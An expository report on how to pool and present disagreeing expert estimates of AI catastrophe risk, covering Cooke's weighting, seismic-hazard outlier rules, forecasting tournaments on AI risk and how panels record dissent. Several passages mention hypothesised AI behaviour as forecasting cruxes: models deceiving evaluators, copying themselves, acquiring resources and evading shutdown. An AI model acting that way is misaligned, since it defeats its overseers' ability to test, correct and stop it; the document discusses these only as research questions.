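Cooke's method combines experts' judgments without requiring them to agree on an answer. *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement*, a summary based on a 2005 textbook by Mark Burgman, says the method assumes that diversity among expert judgments is legitimate. Hanea, Nane and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis*, describe its goal as "rational consensus", in which those who need the answer commit in advance to a way of eliciting and combining the experts' views. One condition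 is that nobody prejudges the experts before the results are in. Experts in both the minority and the majority will find it harder to complain of bias afterward if they have accepted the seed questions beforehand.

### Do performance weights work on new questions?

*Expert Elicitation*, a companion article on the same 33 studies, gives good reason to test experts. It reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The studies date from 2006 to 2015, and in each one a panel of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 seed questions.

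Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored both on the seed questions. This test favors performance weights, because they were set using the same questions. A better test would compare the two methods on the questions the studies were meant to answer, but those answers seldom become known. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest.

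The early results were mixed. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst who first pressed the issue, removed one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily have been due to chance. Lin and Cheng found that performance weights had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but found no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

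Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and the coin then lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one tail from the record, the expert who favours heads looks four times as good as the other, and the weighted forecast for the missing tail drops from 50% to 32%. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse. Removing a question always shifts weight toward whoever did worst on it.

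Later studies removed larger groups of questions. Cooke split 13 panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff and colleagues ran every possible split for 62 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. In 74% of their 75 million predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies, and performance weights had the better combined score in 26. A result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good.

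The advantage came from the information score. On questions that weren't used to set the weights, the performance-weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this a small loss, since the accuracy of individual experts commonly varies by a factor of thousands. A narrower range is useful to a body trying to predict the most likely cost of a project, but a body worried about an unlikely disaster has more to lose if the true value falls outside the range, and may prefer the wider and slightly more accurate one.

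Scores based on ten questions are also unstable. Cooke (2008), replying to Clemen, acknowledged that removing a single seed question often changes the combined panel's calibration score by a factor of two or three. In one of the 33 studies, on San Diego, performance weights beat equal weights on the questions used to set them but did worse on the remaining questions, no matter how many questions were held out.

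The cut-off can exclude dissenting estimates, and these comparisons do not measure that loss. In 12 of the 33 studies, the performance-weighted panel had exactly the same scores as its single best expert, which is what happens when every other expert gets zero weight. One of those panels had 21 members. The other 20 members' estimates may have been poor, but a report that gives only the combined answer leaves them out.

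### One ground-motion expert and the SSHAC process

American nuclear regulators faced the outlier problem in the 1980s, when two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, did the other. Both produced hazard curves, which give the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. For most sites, the studies' mean curves differed significantly, while their median curves were much closer.

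One reason was a single member of Livermore's ground-motion panel, identified in documents as attenuation expert 5 (attenuation is the weakening of shaking with distance). The Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) compares the hazard estimates with and without him for fairly strong shaking, 0.2 times the acceleration of gravity. At a typical nuclear site, Livermore's median hazard was 1.67 times the institute's with him on the panel and 1.06 times without him, so even the medians had differed mostly because of one person. An outlier has little effect on a median only when the other estimates are close together, as the nine at 1% are.

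The mean is more sensitive to a single extreme estimate, because hazard estimates can differ by factors of a hundred or more. If nine experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100, the mean is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times what nine of the ten believe. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) warns that one indefensibly high estimate can "swamp out the impact of all the other experts" and says, without naming anybody, that this had happened in some studies.

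The expert later changed his model. Livermore's other experts also revised their inputs, many of them narrowing their ranges, and the preliminary new mean results for the Savannah River site in South Carolina were significantly lower. The Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) advised the department's facilities to use the median curves from both studies and to leave expert 5 out of Livermore's. Its working group reasoned that leaving him out brought the old results closer to the revised ones. That is a reasonable argument about accuracy, but it doesn't provide a general rule for handling future outliers, who might be right.

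The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) had the job of finding such a rule. Its seven members wrote the 1997 recommendations for the regulator, the Department of Energy and the institute. They concluded that the two studies had differed more because of procedure than earth science. They thought a panel should represent the "legitimate range of technically supportable interpretations" in the whole informed community, and how much credibility each deserves, rather than try to find the one correct interpretation. Later standards use the phrase "center, body, and range of the technically defensible interpretations". One comment on a draft standard, published by Sandia National Laboratories, calls this wording too vague.

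SSHAC changed the role of panel experts from advocating one model to evaluating all the available models. A person or small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs workshops in which advocates present their models and the panel challenges them. Each expert then gives their own estimate and uncertainty, and afterward estimates what the whole community would conclude if everyone had seen the same evidence. An expert can thus record that their estimate is higher than most people's, and explain why, without pretending to agree.

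This separation can reduce a disagreement considerably. In SSHAC's trial workshops, the experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would use. When the committee asked them to divide weight among all the models, their answers were very similar. If the nine experts who estimated 1% did the same exercise, some might put a 5% or 10% weight on the tenth expert's causal story, and their own estimates would rise.

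Budnitz and colleagues prefer equal weights, provided that the experts are equally credible, depend equally on one another's data and models, and together form a fair sample of the community. An expert counts as an outlier only if the estimate is far from everyone else's and the expert cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. In one study, an expert gave a probability of one to earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view a weight of one fifth. But if the expert admits that not one of a hundred colleagues would agree, the integrator can justify a weight of 1 in 100.

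Giving the 30% estimate a weight of 1 in 100 would lower the ten AI experts' mean from 3.9% to about 1.3%, below the officials' threshold. The integrator should do this only if the tenth expert has no good argument. Even so, the method measures how common a view is among informed people. Budnitz and colleagues explicitly prefer to ask whether a position is representative rather than whether it is correct, which makes the discussion less personal. But someone who has noticed a danger before everyone else could get very little weight unless the evaluators take their argument seriously.

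Budnitz and colleagues also see no point in reducing an outlier's weight if it barely affects the result, and they note that unusually low estimates barely affect a mean. In practice, then, integrators will mostly challenge experts who are more alarmed than their peers. An assessment body that borrows the method could correct for this by asking an expert who estimates one in a million for the same quality of evidence as an expert with an unusually high estimate.

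### Seed questions for AI experts

Analysts can find plenty of seed questions about AI, because developers and outside evaluators often have unpublished results. An analyst could ask a panel to estimate how an unreleased model scored on a benchmark, how many novices completed a laboratory task with AI help, or how many incidents a database will record next quarter. The hidden benchmark scores that Lorenz and Fritz used to test simulated experts would also work for human experts. Panel members who work at the company that ran a test would have to skip the question about it.

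It is less clear what a good score would prove. Cross-validation shows that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others from the same study, but not that an expert who can predict next month's benchmark scores can also predict whether governments will respond well to a crisis in 2030. Colson and Cooke mention a five-year tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, in which a small group selected for past accuracy did well enough for their team to win. But those questions were about current events, and the forecasters regularly received results they could learn from.

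Nobody will get that kind of feedback on catastrophes. Suppose five years pass without one. That outcome had a 99% chance if the nine experts were right and a 70% chance if the tenth was, so it favours the nine by only 1.4 to 1. If the two sides disagreed by the same amount on ten independent risks and none of them happened, the evidence would favour the nine by about 32 to 1. Seed questions are therefore more useful when they test the steps in an expert's argument than when they test general knowledge of AI, because each step might be observed several times. An expert whose 30% rests on models deceiving their evaluators could predict how often the next models will do so in controlled tests. The next section discusses the record of AI forecasters so far, which helps show how much to expect from such questions.

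If the nine experts at 1% trained in the same few departments, read the same papers and work for competing AI companies, they may share the same mistakes. If they amount to only three independent sources, counting each source once alongside the tenth expert gives a mean of 8.3% and a geometric mean of 2.5%, both above the threshold. The same correction applies to a panel full of alarmed researchers from one small community. However, deciding how many independent sources a panel contains is largely guesswork, and whoever makes that decision can change the answer.

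Seed questions may also fail to detect the effect of incentives. An employee has no reason to distort an estimate of a benchmark score, but has some reason to understate the harm that the employer's product could do. A campaigner whose organisation raises money to prevent that harm has some reason to overstate it. Cooke's scoring rewards honesty only on questions whose answers will become known, and the question of harm may never be settled. An expert could therefore answer the seed questions honestly, receive a high weight, and then give a biased estimate of the harm.

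For these reasons, a body could use seed questions to identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, but still hesitate to give anyone's view of catastrophe zero weight based on their answers. It could report the equally weighted result next to the performance-weighted one. If the two are similar, there is little reason to argue over the weights.

### Publishing every estimate and testing the decision against each

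How far a body should combine estimates also depends on who will use them. Hanea, Nane and colleagues distinguish an outside decision-maker who consults experts from a group that must decide together. The decision-maker can reasonably give more weight to the better-informed experts, whereas members of the group may expect an equal say. They add a less studied case, in which experts write for readers whose decisions are not yet specified, and give the IPCC's reports as an example. One reader of such a report may act at a risk of 2% and another at 10%, so a single pooled number cannot give both the information they need.

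The alternative is to publish all ten estimates with their reasons, and to state the pooling rule alongside any pooled figure. Seismologists already do something similar. Budnitz and colleagues require reports to show a family of hazard curves as well as the average, and to test how the results change with the inputs. In Cooke's procedure, the analyst removes one expert at a time and recalculates. On the panel of ten, removing the tenth expert lowers the mean from 3.9% to 1%, while removing any of the others raises it to 4.2%. Readers can see from these figures that the case for the safeguard depends on one person.

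Officials can then test each option against each view. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units. A full safeguard costs 2 units and removes the risk, and a partial safeguard costs 0.3 units and halves it. The table shows each option's expected total cost, which is the cost of the safeguard plus 100 times the remaining probability of catastrophe.

| Option | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 30% |
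|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| Partial safeguard | 0.8 | 15.3 |
| Full safeguard | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Having no safeguard costs more than the partial one under both views, so all ten experts could support at least the partial safeguard while still disagreeing about the risk. The full safeguard has a lower expected cost than the partial one if officials think there is more than about an 8% chance that the tenth expert is right. Equal weighting gives that view 10%, just enough to favor the full safeguard, while SSHAC's treatment of an unsupported outlier would give it 1%. Officials can choose between the two safeguards without settling on an exact weight. They can read the tenth expert's argument and judge whether it deserves more or less than about 8%.

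This approach has drawbacks too. Officials who receive ten estimates can pick the one that supports a decision they have already made, which is harder with a single figure produced by a rule fixed in advance. The calculation also needs a number for the harm, and people who disagree about values will not agree on what number to assign to human extinction.

The experts may also disagree about whether the safeguards work. If the tenth expert believes that the partial safeguard would do nothing against the danger behind the 30% estimate, its expected cost in the right-hand column rises from 15.3 to 30.3, slightly worse than no safeguard at all. The apparent agreement on the partial safeguard then disappears. To test decisions this way, an assessment body has to ask each expert about the effect of every option as well as the size of the risk.

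## Can experts who disagree about AI risk settle it by working together?

Officials who receive ten separate estimates still have to judge the tenth expert's argument, and most officials know less about AI than the other nine experts do. The two sides could also examine their disagreement together through an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which they agree on the questions and tests in advance. Forecasting researchers have tried this with the risk of an AI catastrophe, and enough time has passed to check some of their shorter-term forecasts.

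### A method from psychology

In the 1980s two psychologists, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, kept getting opposite results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Erez found that they did, while Latham found that goals set by somebody else worked equally well. With Edwin Locke, a colleague of both, as mediator, they designed a series of experiments together and published the results in 1988. Their earlier results had differed largely because Latham's experimenters gave people reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez's simply told them what it was.

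Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tried to settle a disagreement by working together, but did not succeed. Kahneman's earlier research had shown that many people rate a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description and worded the question clearly. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they ran three experiments and published the results in 2001. They still disagreed about what the results meant, and their article gives both interpretations.

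The three also recommended a procedure for others. The opponents choose an arbiter and design a first study that both consider a fair test. Before it starts, each side writes down which results would change its mind at least a little, and the arbiter keeps the record. Each side may then propose a follow-up, because the first study will seldom be conclusive. The arbiter controls the data and can publish even if one side withdraws.

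Participants write down their predictions because people are good at explaining away unwelcome results. Clark (2022), a psychologist who promotes the method, cites evidence that scientists' prior beliefs and political leanings affect how they evaluate research, including their own. More recently, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes adversarial collaboration as a way for opponents to "jointly design decisive tests".

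Kahneman and Hertwig's study was useful even though neither man conceded, because it gave readers one set of data that both accepted and showed exactly where their interpretations differed. A collaboration could help an assessment body in the same way even if the tenth expert's estimate stayed at 30%, provided that the drafters learned which claim that expert and the other nine disagreed about.

AI catastrophe is a harder subject, because nobody can run an experiment on whether it will happen by 2100. Researchers therefore look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change the views of one or both sides. A good crux can be answered within a few years, so it can partly substitute for an experiment.

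### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events over short periods. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.

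Ordinary forecasting tournaments pay people for accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The Institute therefore also rewarded participants for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants with strong minority arguments a financial reason to explain them well.

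The two groups finished far apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Their figures for a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but by a smaller margin. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views".

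Critics thought the tournament had not given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI and had too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other topics. One participant did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said team discussions faded over the months.

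### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The Institute designed a second study to answer these criticisms. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

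Every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group. They tried to summarise each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when written discussions became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI could be important and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

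Sceptical and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI causes an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning that humanity dies out, or that its population stays below a million or its economy stays tiny for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

The discussions explain little of even this small narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4, which would have reassured them even if they had not joined the study. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median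 rose.

The groups also disagreed about a less extreme disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. So the dispute is about much more than whether a few people would survive somewhere remote.

### How much is a crux worth?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions with answers due by 2030 and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each one. Participants spent longer on a few questions, about an hour per person for each. They estimated how likely the event in a question was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these two numbers and each person's overall estimate of existential catastrophe to calculate its probability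 if the event did not happen.

They then calculated each question's "value of information", which measures how far the answer would be expected to move one person. Take a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The forecaster would go up to 28% if that happened and down to 15.7% if it did not. The size of a move from an old probability p to a new one q is

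q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With logarithms to base 10, the move up scores 0.0080 and the move down 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives the question a value of about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so this question is worth about 2% as much. The score uses logarithms so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk, is not treated as negligible.

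The answer to a question may matter to each side and still leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the "value of discrimination", for pairs of people who disagree. Their leading example is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The table shows the answers of two participants, whom the researchers call Yael and Blake.

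| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 |
| If the testers find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

Yael puts the chance that the testers will find the abilities at 31.5%, and Blake puts it at 15%. The researchers combine the two with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The gap between Yael and Blake would be 30.3 points if the testers find the abilities and 19.2 points if they don't, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

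This narrowing depends on whose probabilities the analyst uses. Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by Yael's own probability of 31.5%, average to today's 22.9%, as they must if Yael is consistent, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. So the pair should expect to converge only to the extent that Blake is right about the testers, in which case Yael will probably end up reassured.

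This was nevertheless the best question the study found. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, one of its two versions narrowed their disagreement more than any other question due for an answer by 2030. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, still far from 25%. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

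Some questions would probably widen the gap. One was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. This was the most informative of the 2030 questions for the concerned group and completely uninformative for the median sceptic. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds, presumably because it trusts them to respond to good evidence.

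Several popular topics had no value as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before release. In an example that accompanies the Forecasting Research Institute's data, a participant gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people, but keeps their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happens.

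No short-term question could have closed most of the gap, if only because the sceptics started so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, so the sceptics' expected movement was bound to be small.

### Why the gap remained

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's list of the other side's arguments mostly matched the other side's own list. But some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and listing an argument is a fairly easy test of understanding.

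Timing explains much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 88% among concerned participants and 90% among sceptics). But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also came closer on a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human wellbeing.

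| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows do not add up to the totals because the median participant can differ from row to row.) An assessment that covers only this century would show a deep split between people who roughly agree that AI is more likely than most technologies to end badly. Sceptics said they expected a long delay because a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans, robots would lag behind software, and societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

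The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to think that many things would all have to happen for humanity to go extinct, while concerned participants tended to think this about survival, since people would have to solve alignment, coordinate between countries and restrain the companies. If an outcome requires five steps and each has an even chance, the outcome has about a 3% chance. Catastrophe is therefore about 3% likely if extinction requires the five steps, and about 97% likely if survival does. The argument has to be about which outcome is the default, and neither a benchmark result nor a new law would settle that.

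Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see real systems behaving dangerously. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed what this means. One argued that people who predict a break with the past have no precedents to cite, so they must rely on theory however they usually reason. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if the argument for AI risk doesn't persuade a group of people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. The same reader thought safety researchers were more likely to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

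The study's small size and imbalance weaken that inference. The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the results cannot show how a typical expert would respond to eight weeks of discussion. The sceptics got the extra reading and question sessions and also put in far more hours, so the study tested more thoroughly whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than whether the sceptical case would persuade concerned participants. With eleven people on each side, chance could have changed the order of many of the cruxes.

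The wording of the questions also caused problems. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. Yet a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this moved neither group's median, partly because participants thought such papers would be easy to produce. One sceptic said of the METR question that a model might pass with a "Yes, but only barely". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong had the opposite worry, that one criterion would be much harder to meet than the others for large models designed for specialised hardware, because it would take a team of human engineers. The answer could then be "no" even if models had acquired most of the abilities in question, which would wrongly reassure the concerned group.

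Researchers are trying to find better cruxes. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to build branching diagrams in which each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. This helps with a weakness of the 2023 study, which asked about one event at a time, so it could not show how people would respond to several surprises together. AI systems may eventually make the work cheaper. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it is not yet known how well they handle conditional questions, which every crux requires.

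### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall. The questions ranged from renewable energy to nuclear weapons, so this is weak evidence about AI in particular.

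Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than domain experts. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. For a single typical result, that favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying this ratio across many results would wrongly treat them as independent, because one faster-than-expected trend in AI can produce all of them.

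Forecasts from the following years also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of them, including his own for LEAP, the Institute's later expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

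| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 |
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 |
| Share of the FrontierMath test that AI solves by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

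The forecast of 2054 came from a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, less than two years before AI began solving important open problems in mathematics. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He attributes his errors partly to expecting progress to slow back toward its pre-2024 rate.

Some forecasts were much more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. These forecasters looked less than a year ahead, and a steady trend is easier to predict over such a short period.

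Forecasters can also expect too much of AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicts AI automating its own development and becoming far more capable than humans within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario was still closer to reality than most of the cautious forecasts. But the cautious forecasters were right about the economy, as Todd acknowledges. Most of them, including Todd, had expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none.

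These results weaken the sceptics' assumption in the 2023 study that very capable AI will take much longer to arrive than its developers think. They do less to weaken the claim that AI will take a long time to change the world once invented, which the economic record so far supports. They have little bearing on the other disagreements, over whether capable systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well societies would respond.

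Mathematics shows how weak the connection can be between AI's progress and forecasters' estimates of its risk. One of the 2023 questions asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median concerned participant. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, which was a big surprise to both sides, but neither had considered the question very relevant to the risk. The median sceptic had planned to put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% after a positive answer, instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant had planned to put it slightly lower after a positive answer than after a negative one.

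Accuracy over two years may also be weak evidence of accuracy over 75. Most research on human forecasting covers questions that are resolved within about two years, and nobody knows how fast skill declines after that. The Institute asks how far to trust a group's estimate for 2100 if that group proves right about 2030, and it has no answer yet. Performance weighting based on these records is therefore more useful for forecasting AI's abilities in two years than for estimating the probability of extinction.

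### Joint texts by opponents

Some opponents have set the probabilities aside and written down what they already agree on. In 2025 several *AI 2027* contributors published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. They supported more transparency from companies and more government capacity to track what AI can do. They also agreed that a secret, rapid burst of self-improving AI inside a company would be bad, though they still disagreed about how likely it is.

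Spoken debates can work similarly. Boeree, in *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, describes an event where Kokotajlo and Ball, a policy analyst, first argued about regulation in the usual way. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and look for a solution both could support.

Experts can agree on policy without agreeing on probabilities. A sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold" of what is acceptable. The nine experts who estimate 1% and the tenth who estimates 30% might likewise support most of the same precautions. Their joint text would still have to state the remaining disagreement, give a reason from each side and, if they can find one, name the crux that both sides would watch.

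## How do scientific panels record a minority opinion?

Opponents who write a joint text must decide how to handle the points on which they disagree. Permanent scientific bodies do this regularly, in different ways. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, prints signed minority opinions. The IPCC describes differing views in the text of its reports. The US National Academies let committee members write dissents, and advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record how each member votes and why.

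### Four sets of rules

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has scientific panels of up to 21 outside experts each. As of January 2026, Article 28(7) of the EU regulation that governs them lets the panels act by majority and adds: "Minority opinions shall be recorded." Article 38 requires EFSA to publish those opinions, so the majority cannot keep a dissent out of the published record.

EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2017), since replaced by newer rules, required at least two thirds of a panel to be present to adopt an opinion, and each member present to state agreement or disagreement. Dissenters had to present their opinion no later than the adoption meeting, identify the passage they disputed, give supporting arguments and put their name to it. The panel then had to discuss the dissent. The panel's comments went into the minutes,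 so a reader might find the dissent in one document and the majority's answer in another. All other individual views stayed confidential, which let members discuss tentative views freely but meant that their doubts were not published under their names unless they wrote a dissent.

The 2017 rules also covered the working groups that prepare drafts for the panels. These groups can include outside specialists who have no vote on the panel. Each group's chair had to report any diverging views to the panel, and the group's minutes had to list any that remained about the final draft.

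The IPCC has no equivalent of a scientist's signed dissent. Under its procedures, chapter authors are to describe differing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. De Pryck and Hulme note that guidance for the sixth assessment called for the "full range of views" without explaining exactly what this meant or how authors should provide it. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts, and the IPCC later publishes their comments with the authors' responses.

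IPCC authors attach a confidence level to their main findings, from "very low" to "very high". The level depends on the strength of the evidence and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. Weak evidence and strong disagreement can both lower it, so readers may not be able to tell the cause from the label alone. Authors can avoid this by rating evidence and agreement separately, which the IPCC's guidance allows.

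The IPCC's members are governments, so only national delegations have the right to record a differing view when the panel approves its summary for policymakers line by line. A chapter author who finds the approved summary too mild has no right to add a dissent to it.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine appoint a committee of volunteer experts for each study. The committee deliberates in private and aims for consensus, and outside reviewers comment on its draft. A member who still disagrees can write a signed dissent, which normally appears as an appendix. In the Academies' 2002 report on fuel-economy standards, the majority found that making cars smaller and lighter had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, did not think the crash data supported that conclusion and explained why in an appendix.

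FDA advisory committees are groups of outside experts who advise on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They usually meet in public and don't write a joint report. When the agency wants a vote, all voting members vote at the same time, and each then states their vote and reasons for the record. This stops members from following whoever speaks first, much as private first estimates do in structured elicitation. The agency publishes records of the meeting and may decide against the committee's advice.

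| | EFSA panels | IPCC | National Academies | FDA committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may dissent | Any panel member | Authors within chapters, governments on summaries | Any committee member | Any voting member |
| When | By the meeting that adopts the opinion | During drafting and at approval | Before the report is final | At the vote |
| Form | Signed text with arguments | Passage in the chapter, or a government's view on record | Signed statement | Individual vote with spoken reasons |
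| Must the majority answer? | It must discuss the dissent (2017 rules) | Authors answer review comments | No fixed duty | No |
| What readers see | The dissent, published with the opinion | Differing views without names, and confidence levels | The dissent, usually in an appendix | Every member's vote and reasons |

Under these rules, EFSA and the National Academies would print the argument of the tenth expert on the AI panel. The IPCC's authors might describe it in a chapter if enough published research supported it. An FDA committee would vote nine to one if the agency asked whether the risk was above 2%, but a much higher threshold would hide the disagreement.

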